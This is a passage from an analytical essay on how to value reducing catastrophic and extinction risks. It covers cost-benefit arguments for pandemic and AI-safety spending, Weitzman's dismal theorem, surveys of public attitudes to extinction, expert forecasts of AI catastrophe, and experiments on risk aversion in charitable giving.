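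The argument depends mostly on how much the programme would cut the risk, which nobody can measure. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given the evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is a cut of at least 0.1 percentage points, and the programme needs a cut of about 0.06 points to break even. A 0.1-point cut seems modest on their estimate of the total risk, because it removes only a twentieth of it. But to accept the same cut, someone who thinks the risk is a tenth as high would have to believe that the programme removes more than half of it.

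A programme can also pass the test when some of its parts would fail on their own. Of the listed costs of about $320 billion, about $300 billion is for pandemics and $20 billion is for nuclear weapons and AI. If the $20 billion achieved half of the 0.1-point cut, the pandemic work would bring benefits of $323 billion, barely more than its cost. If the pandemic work achieved only a third of the cut, its benefits would be less than its cost.

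Shulman and Thornley also argue for the pandemic measures without relying on forecasts of unprecedented disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. If pandemics of that size happen about once a century, lowering the annual risk by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%, is worth $32 billion a year. The measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they narrowly pass a cost-benefit test. Their benefits would exceed their cost by much more if they removed more than a fifth of the risk.

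The result also depends on how analysts value a life, and health analysts often value each year of healthy life instead. At $100,000 per year, a 0.1-point cut in risk is worth about $412 billion, just above the programme's cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers often cite, the cut is worth half as much, and the programme as a whole fails a cost-benefit test unless it reduces risk by more. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no special authority and that nobody has updated it for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s.

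These figures assume risk neutrality. If the government were risk-averse about the state of the world, with R(x) = x^1.5, and counted only two outcomes, catastrophe and survival, the $646 billion benefit would rise to about $960 billion. If it were instead risk-averse about the difference its programme made, with the same function, a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe would be worth about 3% of its expected value. The benefit would then fall to about $20 billion, and the programme would fail a cost-benefit test by a wide margin.

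Longtermists may object that the calculation omits the most important loss, that of humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley answer that a policy based on that loss would in principle demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would then remove it from office. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the longtermist policy. If people are willing to pay something to benefit future generations, the government could add that amount to the calculation and use it to fund projects such as refuges that would help civilisation recover.

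This answer is a strong argument against a policy that puts no limit on sacrifice, but people can think that ending humanity would be especially bad and still limit what the present generation must give up to prevent it. A cost-benefit test may also persuade civil servants more easily than voters.

### How much to spend on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley's programme allows up to $10 billion over a decade for AI safety and governance. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a far larger figure. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones notes many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

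At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. For a risk spread over 20 years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year if the spending removed the whole risk, but only 0.5% if it removed a tenth of it.

Jones therefore builds a model in which the best level of spending depends on how effective it is. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. With American GDP at about $30 trillion, that is $300 billion a year, about 300 times Shulman and Thornley's allowance. Shulman and Thornley add up the cost of particular projects, while Jones calculates how much would be worth spending if money could lower the risk at an assumed rate. His model doesn't show whether there are enough useful projects to absorb $300 billion a year.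 Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure, but that the right one was far above current spending.

### The dismal theorem

All these calculations put a finite price on each death. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2008) presents a "dismal theorem" in which society's willingness to pay for protection against a future catastrophe can become infinite when the possible loss has no limit.

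The theorem needs a probability distribution with very heavy ("fat") tails, and Weitzman argues that limited evidence tends to produce one. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with a known average and spread. It has about a one in 3.5 million chance of landing more than five standard deviations above the average. If a scientist knows the average but has to estimate the spread from nine observations, the chance of exceeding five of her estimated standard deviations is about one in 2,700. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number removes the problem entirely.

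The theorem also needs a utility function with no floor. With utility −1/C, an extra dollar is worth 1/C² times as much as it is at today's consumption, which we can set at 1. The value of guaranteeing one extra dollar in the future is the average of these amounts over everything that might happen. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that consumption has a one in 100 chance of falling to a tenth of its present level, and that each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely:

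| Consumption falls to | Probability | Worth of an extra dollar there | Contribution to the average | Total if losses stop here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | $100 | $1 | $2.10 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 | $13 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $100 | $123 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $1,000 | $1,223 |

(The last column moves the probability of all worse outcomes to the level in that row, and includes about $1 for the case where consumption doesn't fall.)

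Each row is less likely than the one above it but adds ten times as much to the total. If the table continued forever, the total would be infinite, and society would give up almost everything today to guarantee a little consumption later. Discounting doesn't make the total finite, because any fixed fraction of infinity is still infinite.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tails are fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises fast enough as consumption approaches zero. If each further tenfold fall in the table were a thousand times less likely than the one before, the contributions would shrink from $1 to 10 cents to 1 cent, and the total would stay at about $2.10. Nordhaus also objected that a utility function with no floor implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of zero consumption, which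 nobody does. In the last row of the table, the average American would be living on less than $10 a year, and people's ordinary choices could not show how they value money at that level.

Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit. If that value has a ceiling, willingness to pay is finite however fat the tails are, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. With a ceiling of $100, for example, only the total chance of falling to a tenth or below matters, and in the table it is about 1.1%. With a thin-tailed forecast in which this chance was 2%, the guaranteed dollar would be worth about $3 instead of $2.10.

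A ceiling removes the infinity, but the total then depends heavily on where the ceiling is. Moving it down one row in the table multiplies the total by six to ten. Weitzman's theorem already includes such a limit, based on something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, and willingness to pay grows without bound as the limit is relaxed. In a later reply to his critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

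The limit can be set using the value of a statistical life. By Martin and Pindyck's figures, a death is as bad as a fall in consumption to one-eighth of its current level. If no outcome can be worse than that, the guaranteed dollar is worth only about $1.70. But this limit is based on the value of avoiding one person's death, and an extra dollar is no use to anyone after extinction, so society would be paying to lower the chance of extinction rather than for a guaranteed dollar.

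## What the public and experts think of catastrophic and extinction risk

Cost-benefit analysis relies on what people pay for their own safety, but psychologists have also asked people directly how bad extinction would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Parfit's comparison of two wars for surveys in Britain and the United States. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and then said whether going from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100% made the bigger difference. Anyone who chose the second step counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

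Some participants also read an instruction to remember the long-term consequences. Others read that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | No extra information | Reminded of the long term | Told of a wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251 people) | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public (855) | 19% | 39% | 67% |
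| Oxford students (196) | 37% | – | 77% |
| People whose main cause is existential risk (71) | 86% | – | 95% |

Someone who counts only deaths will think the first 80% matters more, because it is four times as many people. If she also counts the future, and thinks survivors would recover fully, she should choose the last 20% if she values the future at more than 60% of the lives of everyone now alive. That is a low threshold by longtermist standards, but without a prompt, more than three-quarters of the British participants did not choose the last 20%.

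Schubert and colleagues think that sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the long-term loss. In Britain the share rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, and to 47% when the catastrophe left people infertile instead of killing them. The infertility result was weaker in the United States and could be due to chance.

The 77% is harder to interpret because it depends on a premise that most people don't believe. In a separate American sample of 183, the average participant expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The reminder about the long term is a fairer test, although participants could also infer from it what the researchers consider important. The question involves no probabilities, so it measures what people value rather than their attitude to risk.

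### Sixth out of eight

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report that 63% of 185 Americans asked about extinction by itself agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing it and should spend 11%.

Another 251 Americans ranked extinction alongside seven other issues, and on average it came sixth. It ranked below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes. Opinions about extinction also varied more than opinions about any other issue.

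People gave extinction low priority even though they thought it was a real possibility. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5% among Americans and 15% among 143 Chinese participants. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, the median answers were 30% and 40%, respectively. In the first American sample, 71% set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk, yet 63% had agreed that extinction should already be the top priority, so at least a third of the sample must have contradicted themselves.

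The thresholds also depend little on the number of deaths. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group. But the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so if both risks are equally easy to reduce, someone who maximises expected value and counts only deaths should have a threshold about 8,000 times lower for the world. Even if she required certainty for the city, her threshold for the world would be only about 0.01%.

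Lowering the threshold had no detectable effect on how people divided resources between extinction and other problems. Coleman and colleagues also tested 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value on another 568 Americans. The training had no detectable effect on how people divided resources either, but it lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, but the priorities seem to depend on the setting. On a scale from −3 (favour the other issue) to +3 (favour preventing extinction), the untrained group averaged −0.68. Two months earlier, the group that hadn't considered the city averaged +0.54 on the same scale, perhaps because its members had just read about a risk that would kill everyone.

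### Forecasts from 2022 to 2026

Experts have made their own estimates of the danger. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute published these medians in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

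| | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The experts thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but they thought extinction was six times as likely. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a catastrophe would cause extinction. The experts may not have been typical of their fields, since 42% had attended effective altruism meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

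The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer either 1% or 6%. It covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both were too optimistic about climate technology and underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

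The institute asked a panel of AI experts about catastrophes again in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The 2022 figure was 20%, but the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 group included specialists in nuclear weapons and disease, and their estimate didn't assume any particular rate of AI progress. The new questions also cover only catastrophe, not extinction.

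The wording of the question may matter even more for the public. In surveys connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the phrasing changed. The similarity between the 5% that Coleman and colleagues found and the experts' 6% is therefore weak evidence that the public and the experts agree.

### Forecasts and attitudes to risk

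A forecaster who puts the risk at 6% isn't more risk-averse than one who puts it at 1%. She believes something different about the world, and might still follow expected value exactly. The table shows how much forecasts and attitudes each matter for a project that would remove a tenth of the extinction risk and could do no harm. It assumes that survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, and gives the project's value as a share of the future's:

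| Decision rule | Risk of 1% | Risk of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| Risk-averse about the world, R(x) = x² | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| Risk-averse about the difference made, R(x) = x² | 0.0001% | 0.0036% |

Aversion to risk about the world roughly doubles the project's value, while using the experts' estimate instead of the superforecasters' raises it about sixfold. A risk-neutral person who trusts the experts should therefore pay three times as much as a risk-averse person who trusts the superforecasters. But for donors who are averse to risk in the difference they make, that aversion matters far more than which forecast they use. Even at a risk of 6%, they value the project at less than a hundredth of its expected value.

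The thresholds of 30% and 40% don't reveal people's attitudes to risk either, because they also depend on how much good people think prevention would do and how much they care about the alternatives. It would be better to ask whether people would rather cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% or from 90% to 89%, since only the risk-averse rule favours the first cut. Even then, people may prefer that cut simply because it removes a larger proportion of the risk.

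### Risk as an excuse

Economists have used real money to measure attitudes to risk in charitable giving. *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley 2016) studied 100 Stanford students who made choices involving payments to themselves or to the American Red Cross. Exley first found how large a donation each student valued as much as receiving $10 themselves. The average was $17.30 among the 57 students in the main analysis. Nearly all the others had refused to give up $10 even for a $30 donation.

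The students then valued lotteries that paid either the full amount or nothing. When they compared a risky donation with a certain donation, they treated risk to the charity almost exactly as they treated risk to their own money. When they compared a risky donation with money for themselves, they became much more cautious about the donation. The table gives its value as a percentage of the certain donation's, and the exponent k that would produce that value under REU with R(x) = x^k:

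| Chance that the charity gets the money | Compared with a certain donation | Compared with money for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% (k = 1.6) | 68% (k = 7.5) |
| 50% | about 50% (k = 1) | about 40% (k = 1.3) |

Exley concludes that people use risk as an excuse not to give. Consistent with this, the students became less cautious about risks to their own money when the alternative was a certain donation. The same pattern appeared among 44 students who chose between money for themselves and money for another participant. In another experiment, Villeval and co-authors found that people use unknown odds as an excuse about as much as known odds.

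Donors who say that work on extinction is too risky may therefore be less risk-averse than they sound. The excuse is most relevant to people deciding whether to give at all. It applies less clearly to Evie, who had already set aside $1,000 and was choosing between two causes. But someone who prefers health for other reasons could also use risk as an excuse.

Buchak's Risk Principle calls for extra caution in choices made for other people. The students in Exley's experiment showed no extra caution when choosing for the charity if their own money wasn't involved. But the worst result for the charity was receiving nothing, so the experiment doesn't show how people choose when they could harm someone.

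No single power function fits the students' choices, because they were cautious about likely prizes but tended to value small chances at more than their expected value. Exley's regression implies that they valued a 5% chance at roughly 16% of the certain amount. If this pattern extended to much smaller chances, both of the extreme futures in Pettigrew's model would get extra weight, and the ranking of the charities would depend on which future got more. But 5% was the lowest chance the students considered, and Pettigrew's long happy future has a probability 5,000 times smaller.

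### Choosing between real charities

In *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) recruited 1,506 people in Britain and analysed the answers of 1,245. Each participant earned 75 pence and could keep it or give some of it to one of two charities. The "sure-thing" charity provided bednets, deworming or cash, and the "probabilistic" charity worked on pandemics, nuclear war or AI risk. Only 36% gave anything, and 85% of those donors chose the sure-thing charity.

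This looks like risk aversion, so Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes measured the participants' attitudes separately. In one task, people could open up to 25 boxes and earn 2 pence for each, but one box contained a bomb that would cost them everything. The researchers classed the 84% who opened fewer than 13 boxes as risk-averse. That figure is slightly too high, since opening 12 boxes has the same expected value as opening 13. In a version of Ellsberg's urn task, 34% were ambiguity-averse. Neither attitude predicted which kind of charity people chose.

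Beliefs about impact predicted choices much better. People who thought the probabilistic charity did a lot of good were more likely to choose it, although some may have adjusted their beliefs to match their choice, since they gave their opinions after choosing. The donors also don't seem to have been rejecting tiny probabilities. When 101 other people rated the charities' chances of success from 0 to 10, the probabilistic ones averaged about 4 and the sure things between 6 and 7.

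The results don't rule out Greaves and colleagues' explanation for why donors avoid long shots. The boxes measured caution about a few pence of one's own money, and someone willing to risk that could still be strongly averse to the risk that her donation achieves nothing. In a later task, each participant saw only one charity, chosen at random. Those whose past giving suggested they cared mainly about results, rather than the pleasure of giving, were more likely to support a probabilistic charity. This fits Greaves and colleagues' suggestion that a wish for personal meaning draws donors towards reliable projects.

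### Should these attitudes guide policy?

Extinction would affect everyone, which is a democratic reason to use public attitudes. Pettigrew's rule for choosing on behalf of others also depends on how risk-averse those people are.

But a government would have to decide which answers to use. Most Americans rate preventing extinction as the top priority when researchers ask about it alone, but it ranks sixth when they ask about it alongside other issues. Schubert and colleagues suggest that unprompted answers may not be people's considered views. In both national samples, people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is some evidence for that view, but careful thinkers can share a mistake, and Coleman and colleagues' participants kept their priorities after a lesson in expected value.

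Even stable answers about everyday gambles would not settle how to rank Pettigrew's charities, because risk functions that agree about birds or boxes of pennies can still rank the charities differently. Someone has to choose between those functions on other grounds, and the people who would live in the future at stake can't be surveyed.

Public opinion is more useful for deciding which precautions people will pay for. In Coleman and colleagues' first American sample, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction, and most thought society should spend more on doing so. A government could act on these views without knowing anyone's risk function, though it would still have to decide how much to spend.
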